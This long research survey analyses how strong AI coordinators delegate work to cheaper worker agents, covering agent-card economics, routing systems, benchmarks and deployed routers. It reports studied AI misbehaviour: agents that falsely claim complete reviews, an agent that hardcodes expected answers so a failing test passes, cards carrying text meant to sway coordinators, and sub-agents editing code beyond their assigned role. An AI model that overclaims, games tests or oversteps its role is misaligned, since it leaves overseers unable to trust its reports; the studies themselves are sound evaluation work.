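Suppose half the agents that offer to fix date bugs succeed 92% of the time and the other half 55%, the rates Mittal uses in a simulation. A correct fix is worth $1 to the buyer, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The reliable agents cost 80 cents per task to run and the unreliable ones 30 cents. If buyers could tell the two kinds apart, they would pay up to 92 cents per task for a reliable agent, and its provider would make a profit.

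But a card costs nothing to write, so providers of unreliable agents can publish the same description as everyone else. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 73.5 cents. At that price the reliable providers lose money and leave the market. The remaining agents succeed 55% of the time, and once buyers learn this, the price falls to 55 cents.

Reliable agents may disappear even if they can cover their costs, because their providers can earn more by switching to the cheap model without changing the agent's published description. If a reliable agent costs 70 cents to run, its provider makes 3.5 cents per task, but would make 43.5 cents after the switch.

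Small models' self-assessments tend to be too high, so a provider who simply published them would mislead buyers without lying. Mittal considers such honest mistakes the typical case.

In Mittal's simulation, half the providers began with reliable agents, but almost none were still paying for reliability after a few rounds. The simulation contains no language models and assumes its success rates, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. The public market is very small so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found only 310 valid agent cards.

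The argument is strongest for work that is hard to check, because a wrong estimate does much less harm when checking is easy and reliable. A card that overstates an agent's ability is therefore much more dangerous when the agent writes the fix than when it writes the script that reproduces the bug.

### What happens when some agents exaggerate

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, while three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. A router that always chose the agent with the highest claim sent every task to one of these three and got an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random.

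Prakash then varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and by how much. Following the claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those where at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a fair amount. When few agents exaggerated, or they did so only slightly, following the claims could still be better than choosing at random.

A third router scored 0.95 using what Prakash calls attested quality, which in the simulation was each agent's true quality. The figure therefore shows how well a router can perform with perfect information. A real testing service would be less accurate.

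Prakash also tested real models on ten reasoning tasks, using Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. Prakash gave the restricted copy the highest claim. Choosing agents by their claims scored 8.9 out of 10, while choosing at random and always using Sonnet both scored 9.3. Differences this small mean little with only ten tasks and Sonnet as the judge. In both experiments, Prakash decided which agents would have exaggerated claims, so neither shows how often or how much real providers exaggerate.

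### What a signature proves

An A2A provider can sign its card by adding a code computed from the card's exact text and a secret key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. If a company signs a card saying that its agent fixes 99% of date bugs, the signature proves that the company made the claim, but the agent may still fix only half of them.

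Signatures help guard against impostors and let a coordinator link an agent's past results to the right provider. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or text meant to influence the coordinator. They found a real card containing the claim that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain questions. Two reviewers judged that card malicious and 27 other cards suspicious.

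A language model can screen cards for this kind of text. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 cards that the reviewers distrusted and 5% of the others, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the others. Such screening can catch boasts and hidden instructions, but not a modest, well-written claim that is false. The reviewers also judged only the text, so nobody knows how many of the 310 agents can do what is described on their cards.

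### Ways to support a claim

Mittal proposes adding test results to the card. A provider would state, for example, that its agent succeeds 91% of the time on a named test and that accuracy drops on inputs longer than 8,000 tokens. It could also list the model version the agent runs and the date the result expires. An independent tester could run the test and sign the result, which is called attestation. Prakash suggests labelling each quality figure with its source, so that a coordinator can ignore figures that come only from the agent itself.

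Coordinators can save money by sharing the results of agent tests. The roughly 140 trials needed for an accurate success rate cost $35 at the earlier price, or 35 cents per coordinator if 100 split the cost. But a provider can pay a tester for a good report, or quietly switch to a cheaper model after the test. Mittal proposes that testers publish their full records so that others can repeat the tests. This would expose invented results, but it wouldn't reveal that a tester had chosen tasks the agent was good at, and it doesn't work for tests that must stay private.

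Reputation systems apply the track-record methods described earlier to results from real work, pooled across many buyers. They cost little if buyers already check results, but errors in the checks distort the record. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and the check misses 20% of failures. The recorded success rate will be 76%, which is above the earlier break-even point of 73%, so coordinators will keep using an agent that loses them money. Providers can also start again under a new name or arrange good ratings for each other, and new agents may find it hard to get work because they have no record.

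A coordinator can also set trial tasks to which it already knows the answer. Mittal estimates that this takes at most one extra call for each new pairing of agent and task, but one call isn't enough, because an agent that succeeds 55% of the time will pass more often than not. Requiring five passes in a row would admit only 5% of such agents, but it would also reject a third of the agents that succeed 92% of the time. At 10 cents per attempt, five trials cost 50 cents, about as much as one handover to a 92% agent saves with the imperfect check. Trials therefore make sense for work that will recur. They are less useful if a provider can recognise them and use a stronger model for them alone.

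These methods deter exaggeration only if keeping up a false claim costs a provider more than it earns. In the date-bug market, passing for a reliable agent brings in an extra 37 cents per task. A provider that expects to do 100 tasks before anyone notices would gain $37, so it would be willing to spend a few dollars on repeated attempts at a test.

Most of these safeguards are unnecessary when one operator owns all the agents. A developer who runs Fable as the coordinator and Haiku as the worker gains nothing by exaggerating Haiku's abilities. The developer also knows which model and tools each worker has, can retest after any change and can record every result. The developer may still overrate Haiku by mistake, but can correct its description using a log of its results on the system's own subtasks, without signatures or outside testers. Large companies are an intermediate case, because a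 team whose budget depends on how often others use its agent has some of an outside provider's reasons to oversell it.

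## Full trials of a strong coordinator with cheaper workers

A developer who owns every agent can test delegation directly by running the whole team on complete jobs and comparing its success rate and cost with those of the strong model alone. Gu and Lin did this with Delegent, a harness built around Claude Code. The coordinator was GPT-6.1 Sol. The sub-agents ran on either Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation graphics card, or MiniCPM5-2B, which can run on a laptop.

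### Routing by role

Delegent routes requests without estimating task difficulty. Claude Code names a model in every request, and a small relay program uses that name to route it. Requests from the main conversation go to Sol, while requests from sub-agents and minor background jobs go to the small model. Sol therefore controls how much the small model does by deciding when to start a sub-agent.

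For those decisions, Sol has a short written instruction to delegate investigation (finding the relevant code, explaining how it works, reproducing the bug) and verification (running the tests), and to make the code changes itself. The instruction includes the reason, which is that the cheapest plan is the one with the fewest Sol steps.

For the invoice bug, Sol would write a brief of perhaps 45 words, its average on DeepSWE. The sub-agent would work in a fresh context and send back at most 150 words, with file paths, line numbers and exact error messages. Sol would see none of the sub-agent's tool output. Because reports can be wrong, Sol's instruction is to check a fact before basing a fix on it.

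On search tasks, a sub-agent returns an answer, supporting quotations and a confidence rating. The harness records whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document. This check takes almost no compute and catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the answer.

### Cost, time and short tasks

On all three coding benchmarks, the teams solved about as many tasks as Sol alone for roughly a third to a half of the cost:

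| Tasks | Sol alone | With 27B sub-agents | With 2B sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 solved, $0.24 each | 46, $0.11 | 47, $0.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63, $0.62 | 63, $0.23 | 62, $0.27 |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29, $2.11 | 29, $0.70 | 30, $0.71 |

These figures include only Sol's charges. A developer who rented the 27B model from a provider would pay a total of $0.81 per DeepSWE task (38% of the cost of using Sol alone) and $0.14 per SWE-bench Verified task (57%).

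Sol answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both alone and with 27B sub-agents, but the sub-agents cut its cost from 9.1 cents to 3.7 cents per question. The saving was smallest, 37%, on a collection of files that Sol could search for exact words, because that search returned only the matching lines. When the search tool returned whole documents, delegation saved 69% to 75%. These figures exclude the cost of running the 27B model, which made 194 calls per question on average. The saving is therefore clear for someone who can run the model on a spare graphics card, but unknown for someone who has to rent it.

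Delegation also took longer. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and a short SWE-bench Verified task took about twice as long.

Delegation saved a much larger share of the cost on longer tasks. On coding tasks that Sol could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, the team's median cost was about 60% of Sol's, and 11% of the tasks cost more with delegation. On tasks that took Sol more than 200 calls, the median was about a quarter of Sol's cost, and delegation never cost more. A coordinator could use a forecast of task length to decide whether to delegate, but Gu and Lin grouped the tasks by how many calls Sol actually made, which a coordinator wouldn't know in advance.

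The savings from delegation also depend on how the coordinator works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts, and when working alone it took only 18 turns per DeepSWE task, compared with Sol's 84. It had less routine work to hand over, so delegation cut its cost by only 31%.

### The instruction and the worker

MiniCPM5-2B had failed all 30 of the DeepSWE tasks it tried alone, and Qwen3.8-27B had solved five of them. As sub-agents they did equally well, but only when Sol had the instruction. Gu and Lin ran the same 50 DeepSWE tasks with and without it. The percentages are Sol's charges relative to the usual setup, in which Claude Code lets Sol start sub-agents that also run on Sol:

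| Sub-agents run on | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 29 solved, 100% | 34 solved, 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28, 55% | 29, 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22, 51% | 30, 34% |

Without the instruction, the team with the 2B model solved seven fewer tasks than Sol alone, but with it the team solved no fewer. The weaker sub-agents mostly needed more attempts, making 106 calls per task compared with 82 for the 27B model. They also went beyond legwork in 9 of the 50 runs by editing the program's source files.

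Gu and Lin attribute about three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the cheap model, but this split depends on which change comes first. Adding the instruction first lowers the cost from 100% to 60%, and then switching to the 27B model lowers it to 33%. In the opposite order, switching models lowers the cost from 100% to 55%, so the cheap model accounts for two thirds of the saving.

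The right-hand column also allows a stricter test than the comparison with Sol alone. With the same instruction, Sol solved 34 tasks when its sub-agents were also Sol, and 29 and 30 when they were the small models. If that difference is real, using the small models meant solving four or five fewer tasks. Using Sol for the sub-agents would cost about 56 cents more per task than using the 27B model, or $5.60 for each extra task solved, which is worth paying if a failure costs more than that.

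### Can a rule about kinds of work replace estimates?

The instruction is a rough capability estimate that the developers made once for whole kinds of work. Small models get work that Sol can check cheaply, so its break-even success rate is low. The instruction doesn't require a probability of success for each subtask.

The 27B model, working alone, solved a sixth of the DeepSWE tasks it tried, which gives a rough idea of how much finer estimates could add. A coordinator that identified those tasks perfectly and handed them over would save at most about a sixth of the remaining 70 cents per task, or 12 cents, compared with the $1.41 that the rule and the cheap model together had already saved. Finer estimates might also reveal small edits within harder tasks that the 27B model could write, but Delegent provides no evidence on this because its instruction reserves all code changes for Sol.

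A larger experiment supports the same division of labour. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, used the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation but no source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests grade the result. The coordinator was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers told it to delegate only one stage of the work, or all of them. Its sub-agents ran on Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token, or on Sol. These are the average scores out of 100 and the costs per task, over three runs:

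| Work for the sub-agents | Luna sub-agents | Sol sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and planning | 60.1, $0.40 | 63.4, $1.12 |
| Writing code | 56.4, $0.43 | 59.6, $0.78 |
| Testing | 58.7, $0.44 | 60.0, $1.07 |
| All three | 56.9, $0.52 | 63.1, $2.29 |

Sol alone, with the same advice on how to work, scored 57.7 for $0.38. Luna was therefore useful for finding out how the original program behaved, but made the result slightly worse when it wrote code. With Sol's sub-agents, delegating only the planning did as well as delegating everything, at half the cost.

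Unlike in Delegent, no team in the table cost less than Sol alone. One likely reason is that Sol alone made only about 22 tool calls per ProgramBench task, which left little routine work to hand off. The savings in Delegent were also smallest on short runs.

The best stage to delegate can change with the task. Commit0-Lite is a set of 16 Python libraries to rebuild. The agent receives an outline of the files and functions, so much of the planning is already done. Samway and colleagues found that delegating the code writing worked best there, although 16 tasks are too few to rely on.

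Cheap workers also couldn't make up for a weaker coordinator. Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, scored at most 51.9 with Luna workers, less than Sol scored alone. Teams of only Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cost about twice as much as one Haiku agent and did no better.

### What 50 tasks can support

Even when two systems each solve 29 of 50 tasks, one may be noticeably worse. Suppose they disagree on ten tasks, each solving five that the other fails. The 95% interval for the difference between their success rates is about ±12 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a real loss of ten points. On Delegent's three coding benchmarks, Sol alone and the team with the 27B model each solved 138 of 175 tasks. If they disagreed on a fifth of these, the interval would be about ±7 points.

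The search results are much stronger evidence that delegation did no harm. Each system failed 31 of the 694 questions, so their results differed on at most 62, and the interval for the difference in failure rates is no wider than about two points either way. The savings are also well supported, since Sol's cost with the 27B model fell by more than half on eight of the nine task sets.

The 2B team went from 22 tasks to 30 with the instruction, but it is harder to judge whether this gain was due to chance. If the two versions disagreed on 12 tasks or fewer, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If they disagreed on 14, it would be slightly more than 5%. The gap between 29 and 34 tasks with stronger sub-agents is smaller and could more easily be due to chance.

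Samway and colleagues measured how much the same system's scores vary between runs. The score on a single task changed by 6 to 11 points on average, but the average over 200 tasks had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. With 50 tasks, the standard deviation from rerunning alone would be about twice as large.

### Coordinators that learn whom to call

Delegent depends on a rule that people wrote, but other developers train the coordinator. Several of them reverse the usual roles by putting a small model in charge of stronger ones. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a coordinator with 8 billion parameters that can call a web search, a code interpreter, specialised mathematics and coding models, and general models up to GPT-5. It works for up to 50 turns, and at each one it reasons about the task, makes a call and reads the result. Another language model describes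 each available model after reading that model's attempts at ten sample tasks and noting which ones succeeded.

The training reward is zero for a wrong answer. For a right answer, it is a weighted sum of accuracy, low cost, speed and the use of tools the user prefers. The program scales each quantity from 0 to 1 across a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, low cost has a weight of 0.5, and nothing else counts. Two right answers cost $0.10 and $0.30, and a wrong one costs $0.05. The three attempts score 0.8, 0 and 1 for low cost, so the right answers get rewards of 1.4 and 1, while the wrong one still gets 0. The coordinator then becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with above-average rewards.

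Su, Diao and colleagues report that untrained coordinators chose poorly among models. GPT-5 called GPT-5 mini most of the time, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. They think coordinators tend to favor related models and to pick the strongest one regardless of cost. But call counts alone are not enough evidence that the choices were wrong, since a small model may often need a strong one's help.

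*SkillOrchestra* gives the coordinator a handbook without changing the coordinator itself. To write the handbook, a language model compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same question and names the skill that made the difference. The program then counts each agent's successes and failures on each skill, the same kind of record as Qiao's. For each new step, the coordinator picks the agent with the best combination of estimated success on the skills needed and low cost.

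The coordinator in Ruan and colleagues' AOrchestra can only delegate or finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the coordinator's instruction over five rounds. In each round, it read six runs with their results and costs, then proposed edits. In Uno-Orchestra, Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to coordinate nine commercial models, using the reward described earlier.

Difficulty has the most explicit role in DAAO, the system described in *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2026). A small neural network turns the text of a question into a difficulty score *d* between 0 and 1. During training, its penalty is −ln(1 − *d*) if the system solves the question and −ln *d* if it fails, so training lowers the score after a success and raises it after a failure. The number of stages in the workflow is *d* times the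 maximum, rounded up. With a maximum of four, a question gets one stage if *d* = 0.2 and three if *d* = 0.7. Other parts of the network choose a method for each stage, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between agents, and a model to carry it out.

The score *d* estimates how likely DAAO itself is to fail, so it can be circular. If a question needs three stages, failures with one stage will raise *d* until the question gets three. Successes will then lower *d* until the question gets too few again.

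These are the main results:

| System | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | Humanity's Last Exam, hard questions from many fields | GPT-5: 35.1% | 37.1%, about 2.5 times as cost-efficient |
| SkillOrchestra | FRAMES, questions that require several searches | ToolOrchestra: 76.3%, $92.70 in total | 84.3%, $72.70 |
| Uno-Orchestra | 13 benchmarks | AgentOrchestra, another team of agents: 66.2%, $1.21 per question | 77.0%, $0.10 |
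| AOrchestra | GAIA | The same system before its instruction improved: 72.1%, $0.70 per task | 75.2%, $0.57 |
| DAAO | MATH | MasRouter, a router for teams of agents | Higher accuracy at 41% of the running cost |

Comparisons with rival systems depend on how well the researchers set up the rivals. In its own paper, ToolOrchestra cost about 30% as much as GPT-5 on FRAMES and on a test of tool use. When Cui and colleagues ran it on their 13 benchmarks, it averaged 44% and cost 81 cents per question, eight times as much as their own system.

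### Did better estimates produce the gains?

The ToolOrchestra and DAAO results in the table compare whole systems. ToolOrchestra differs from GPT-5 in its coordinator, its tools and its range of models, and it can also call GPT-5. DAAO differs from MasRouter in its difficulty score and in how it builds a workflow. These comparisons show that the systems saved money, but not how much of the saving came from estimating difficulty or capability well.

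The strongest evidence that estimates help comes from an experiment in *SkillOrchestra* on 100 FRAMES questions. Without the handbook, the coordinator got 71% right and spent $122.90. With it, the same coordinator got 85% right and spent $9.30. SwarmBench also found that model descriptions based on past runs helped coordinators. But SkillOrchestra's handbook also contains advice on when to search and when to write code, so the improvement can't be attributed to its success rates alone. A version with only broad skills got 80.4% right and cost $15.10. The full handbook's extra detail therefore seems to have saved money, but with so few questions, its gain in accuracy over that version could be chance.

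Training with a reward doesn't guarantee useful estimates. Router-R1, which was trained to choose from a pool of models over several turns, sent 98% of its calls to the most expensive model. *SkillOrchestra* chose from the same pool and sent that model 15% of its calls. It answered more questions correctly (47.4% versus 41.6%) and cost about a quarter less.

A simple calculation casts doubt on the value of the AOrchestra coordinator's model choices. Ruan and colleagues also ran the system with every sub-agent on the same model. It solved 67.9% of the GAIA tasks at $0.14 per task with DeepSeek V3.2, and 80.0% at $0.79 per task with Gemini 3 Flash. If a developer used Gemini for a random 66% of tasks and DeepSeek for the rest, the average cost would be $0.57 and the success rate would be 75.9%. When the coordinator chose the models using its improved instruction, the cost was the same and the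 success rate was slightly lower, at 75.2%. The instruction improved the coordinator's choices, but they were still no better than choosing randomly between these two models in that proportion.

The context given to sub-agents mattered in AOrchestra too. On 50 GAIA tasks, they received either no background, the coordinator's entire history or a selection made for the subtask. The scores for each difficulty level imply that the system solved 42, 42 and 46 tasks under these three conditions, in that order (the paper's overall averages are slightly different). The coordinator's ability seems to matter more. When Qwen3-8B replaced Gemini as coordinator and the sub-agents stayed the same, accuracy fell from 80% to 57%. Training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 example runs raised accuracy to 68.5% but nearly doubled the cost.

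Uno-Orchestra kept the workers fixed while training the coordinator. The untrained coordinator averaged 48.1% at 18 cents per question, and the fully trained one averaged 77.0% at 10 cents. The workers didn't change, so the improvement must come from the coordinator's decisions. But training changed how it divided tasks, which workers it picked and when it answered directly, and this comparison doesn't separate those effects.

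Cui and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the coordinator that could see the workers' real names. Accuracy rose by less than one point in each field, but the cost per question rose from 16 cents to 82 cents. The names apparently led the coordinator to choose expensive models that it rarely needed, which shows that relying on a model's reputation can be expensive. The comparison is weak evidence about the coordinator's skill at estimating capability, because when the labels were hidden and reshuffled, it couldn't tell a strong worker from a weak one before trying them.

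### Can the coordinator believe the report?

All these systems depend on what the workers send back. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report how much work they have done. Twelve models reviewed sets of 100 to 519 files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the context limits of the commercial models. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

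Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

In this first experiment, the agents chose whether to delegate. GLM-5.3 started sub-agents in 74 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models never did. Among incomplete reviews by Sonnet and Fable, 56% of those with sub-agents contained an explicit false claim, compared with 74% of those without. This comparison is observational, and the agents delegated more in some scenarios than in others, so the difference may come from the scenarios.

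Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with six Claude and GPT models, in which they required sub-agents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600:

| | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that covered every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

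Delegation made the reviews more thorough, so fewer reports were misleading overall. But when a review was incomplete, the report was even less likely to disclose that. The experiment varied whether the agents delegated, not how capable their sub-agents were, and it graded the final report to the user rather than the sub-agents' reports to the coordinator.

One of the twelve models was Qwen3.8-27B, Delegent's larger worker, which falsely claimed a complete review in 42 of 100 runs. Those reviews were much bigger than a typical Delegent subtask, so its reports to Sol may be more reliable. Still, a claim of completeness is harder to check than the other things a worker reports. If a worker reports that the only function that computes due dates is on line 40 of a file, Sol can confirm the location in one step, but it would have to repeat the search to confirm that there are no others.

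The harness already records every tool call, so it could easily attach a list of the files the worker opened to each report. A count of the lines read would be better, since in 18% of the runs that opened every file, the agent had read less than half of the text. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 2% of the others, so large unread parts are a good reason to send the worker back.

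## Deployed systems and practitioners' reports

Few developers publish a trial like Delegent's. Most publish advice, product announcements or accounts of a single project, and many work for companies that sell models or the software that connects to them. These sources are good evidence of how developers choose workers, but they rarely include a count of failures or a control, such as the strong model doing the same work alone, so they are poor evidence of how well the choices turn out.

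### Work whose errors are easy to spot

In Anthropic's November 2026 guide, Osmani recommends starting most work on Opus and using Haiku or Sonnet for sub-agents that search files, read logs or summarise, because wrong answers are "cheap to spot" and the main model makes the judgement calls anyway. This argument rests on how easily errors can be caught rather than on how capable the smaller models are. It holds for a wrong line number, but not for a missed function, which Opus could detect only by repeating the search.

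Osmani also warns that a clear specification doesn't make a task easy. A migration or performance optimisation can have an exact definition of success and still need Opus, or Fable if it is a major one. Suppose the brief is to make the accounting program's monthly run finish in ten minutes without changing any total. Anyone can check the result by timing the run and comparing the totals, but a small model may never find the change that achieves it. A clear specification makes delegation worthwhile at a lower success rate, but it doesn't make the worker more likely to succeed.

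The guide's table of tasks gives a one-line reason for each choice but no success rates. The guide compares only Claude models, and Anthropic earns money whichever one a reader picks. Delegent's small workers, by contrast, came from other developers.

### Lowering the effort instead of changing the model

Osmani suggests changing the effort setting before changing models. At a lower setting, the model thinks less and makes fewer tool calls, so it uses fewer tokens at the same price per token. Effort is effectively a fifth setting for a sub-agent, along with its instruction, context, tools and model.

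Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends low effort for well-specified tasks and fast sub-agents, medium for interactive coding, and high for hard coding, research and long unattended runs. In the company's own tests, Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher settings. Going from medium to high raised most scores, but the next level up raised coding scores only slightly and used many more tokens. Anthropic describes these results without giving the scores.

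Lowering the effort can also be cheaper than switching models mid-conversation, because a beta feature lets developers lower it without losing the prompt cache. Re-reading a 150,000-token Fable conversation from the cache costs 3 cents, while moving it to Opus costs 75 cents because Opus has to process all of it again. Opus would then have to write about 36,000 tokens before its lower output price made up the difference, ignoring its lower price for new input.

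Raising a model's effort only partly substitutes for using a better model. Osmani notes that more effort adds no knowledge or skill, and that above the high setting, one more level can cost as much as a bigger model. At low and medium effort, Fable is also more likely to stop before it has finished, perhaps with a list of what remains, so a coordinator that lowers a worker's effort has to check that the work is complete. *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It* (Jozefiak, 2026) reports that too much effort can also do harm. At the maximum setting, Fable 5 ran up a frightening bill and turned a two-line fix into a larger rewrite, though this is one user's impression, without measurements.

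### The case for a single agent

Three weeks before Osmani's guide, Anthropic advised some customers to use fewer sub-agents. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports comparisons at several large companies between three designs: one long prompt that covers everything, a coordinator with sub-agents, and a single agent with "skills", which are instructions and tools the agent loads only when needed. The single agent with skills frequently gave the best quality, and often cost less and answered faster.

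The article criticises sub-agents that each serve a single team or type of problem. Large companies tend to build these, so the system ends up copying the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist sub-agents behind its customer service agent, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and each handover added delay. Anthropic also often sees proposed designs with a classifier first, then a fixed series of reasoning steps, and a coordinator on top. According to the article, the feedback is often that the model no longer needs most of this structure, and that a clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would handle most of the work.

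Anthropic still recommends sub-agents in three cases:

- a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up
- several tasks need to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards
- a single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict

A worker that searches for the date function fits the second case, so the October article and the November guide are compatible. Splitting work by subject makes agents pass a customer's problem back and forth, while a search needs only a short brief and returns a short answer. But none of the three cases mentions a cheaper model. A developer who wants a sub-agent only because it is cheaper should compare it with a single agent at lower effort.

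Anthropic's staff made these comparisons, and the company sells the platform on which customers build either design. A developer also can't tell from words like "frequently" and "often" how many deployments did worse after the change.

### What happened to GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ordinary users a router that automatically chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, according to its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The router considered the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on which answers users preferred, when they switched models by hand, and whether answers were correct. The first two signals reflect users' preferences, which may not match correctness. The announcement gives no figure for how often the router chose well.

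Complaints began within days. Some users missed older models, and developers reported worse performance. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router. OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

The router also raised OpenAI's costs, because most free users had been on the cheap model and it sent some of their queries to the expensive one. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A router saves money if the alternative is to send every query to the expensive model.

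On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. According to the release note quoted by Gizmodo, the aim was to maximise choice. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router at that point. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI had also begun to let the fast model decide when to think. The independent developer Simon Willison distinguished this change from the router in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. By GPT-5.5, users could turn automatic switching off. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* tells users to pick a thinking level themselves. Plus and Pro users no longer have an automatic option on the web, though Business customers still have one.

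This history doesn't establish whether the router predicted difficulty badly, because cost, attachment to older models and a wish for control all played a part, and OpenAI didn't compare the router with a single model on the same requests in its announcement.

### Routing by the kind of work

LiteLLM sells a gateway, a program through which developers send requests to models from many companies. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* describes LiteLLM's experimental router, which chooses a model based on what the agent is doing rather than how difficult the work is. The router classifies each tool call as exploring, implementing or verifying, using simple rules such as treating a text search as exploring and a test command as verifying. It switches models when two calls in a row belong to a new phase. Claude Sonnet 5 handles the opening steps, DeepSeek V4 Flash explores, Claude Opus 5 writes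 the code and Claude Haiku 4.5 verifies it. All four work in the same conversation, so none of them has to write a brief or a report.

Khalil's team ran the router on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared it with Opus on the nine that both solved:

| | Opus alone | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks that both solved | $2.82, 112 steps | $1.51, 205 steps |
| The other three tasks | Not given | $1.61, 177 steps |

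The headline result, "same quality" for 46% less money, covers only tasks that both the router and Opus solved, so equal quality was guaranteed. The other three tasks took more than half of the router's spending, and Khalil doesn't give their results. If Opus had done them at its average of 31 cents each, the saving over all 12 would have been 17%. The true saving could be higher, because harder tasks would probably have cost Opus more, but the router may also have failed tasks that Opus solved. LiteLLM has an interest in a good result, since the post invites customers to help develop the router. Khalil acknowledges that 12 tasks is a small sample.

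Switching between models also added cost in the test. Each Opus step cost about 4.7 cents in the router and 2.5 cents when Opus worked alone. One likely reason is that Opus had to process text that other models had added since its last turn. The three extra tasks and the high effort setting may also have contributed.

Khalil avoids using difficulty because a classifier almost always rates a coding request with tools attached as hard. An experiment in *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) supports this. The researchers trained a small model on 2,000 graded runs to predict from a task's description whether Qwen3.8-27B would solve it. The small model was right on 99.55% of its training examples, but it chose Qwen for only one task in the test benchmarks. Qwen alone could solve 29% of the tasks in DeepSWE and 70% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

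Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, also found that routing by kind of work worked better than routing by difficulty, but divides the work into "judgment" (deciding what is correct) and "labor" (carrying out something already specified). If nobody can write the test for success before a step begins, the step counts as judgment. For the invoice bug, Khalil's router would have Opus write the fix, whereas Mane would have the strong model decide how to fix it and a cheap one write the code. With a two-line fix, describing the change takes about as long as making it, so Mane's rule is better suited to large, repetitive edits.

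Mane, a software engineer at Philo, found that a 27-billion-parameter model came close to a frontier model at applying a change that Mane had already described, but was bad at checking its own work. Mane set a task in which the honest result was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using one family of models, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected answer into the code. Khalil's router has a cheap model read test results. This is safer when a stronger model has written the code, but the cheap model still decides whether the work is done.

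Checking everything with the strong model could use up the savings, so Mane has the reviewer read only the specification and the changed lines. Mane also recommends recording the share of each model's work that reviewers accept unchanged. A fall in that share would show that a worker had got worse after an update. Mane writes as a user of these systems, not a seller, but gives no success rates for the two kinds of routing.

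### Leaving the choice to the coordinator

Other developers let the strong model decide which model to use. In July 2026 Willison told Claude Code to use its own judgement in picking a cheaper model for each coding task and to run that model in a sub-agent. Claude saved the request as a standing note and added its own details. Under the note, Sonnet would do substantial coding and Haiku would make mechanical edits, while the main model would keep design, auditing and review.

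Willison reported that the arrangement seemed to work well and that the monthly or weekly allowance for Fable was shrinking more slowly. Willison did not compare it with using Fable alone or count how often Fable had to redo a worker's code. Under the note, workers write code, a task that Delegent's instruction reserves for the strong model. Delegating that task made results slightly worse in Samway and colleagues' trial.

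Models differ widely in how readily they delegate. Li, Jiang and colleagues told three strong models to pass the rest of a DeepSWE task to Qwen once certain signs of progress appeared. Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks, and GLM-5.3 did so in six. GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time, but so late that the average cost fell only from $5.32 to $3.75. Anthropic's advice on Fable 5.2 covers the opposite problem, sessions that start more sub-agents than the task needs. Developers who let the coordinator decide when to delegate should therefore track how often it does.

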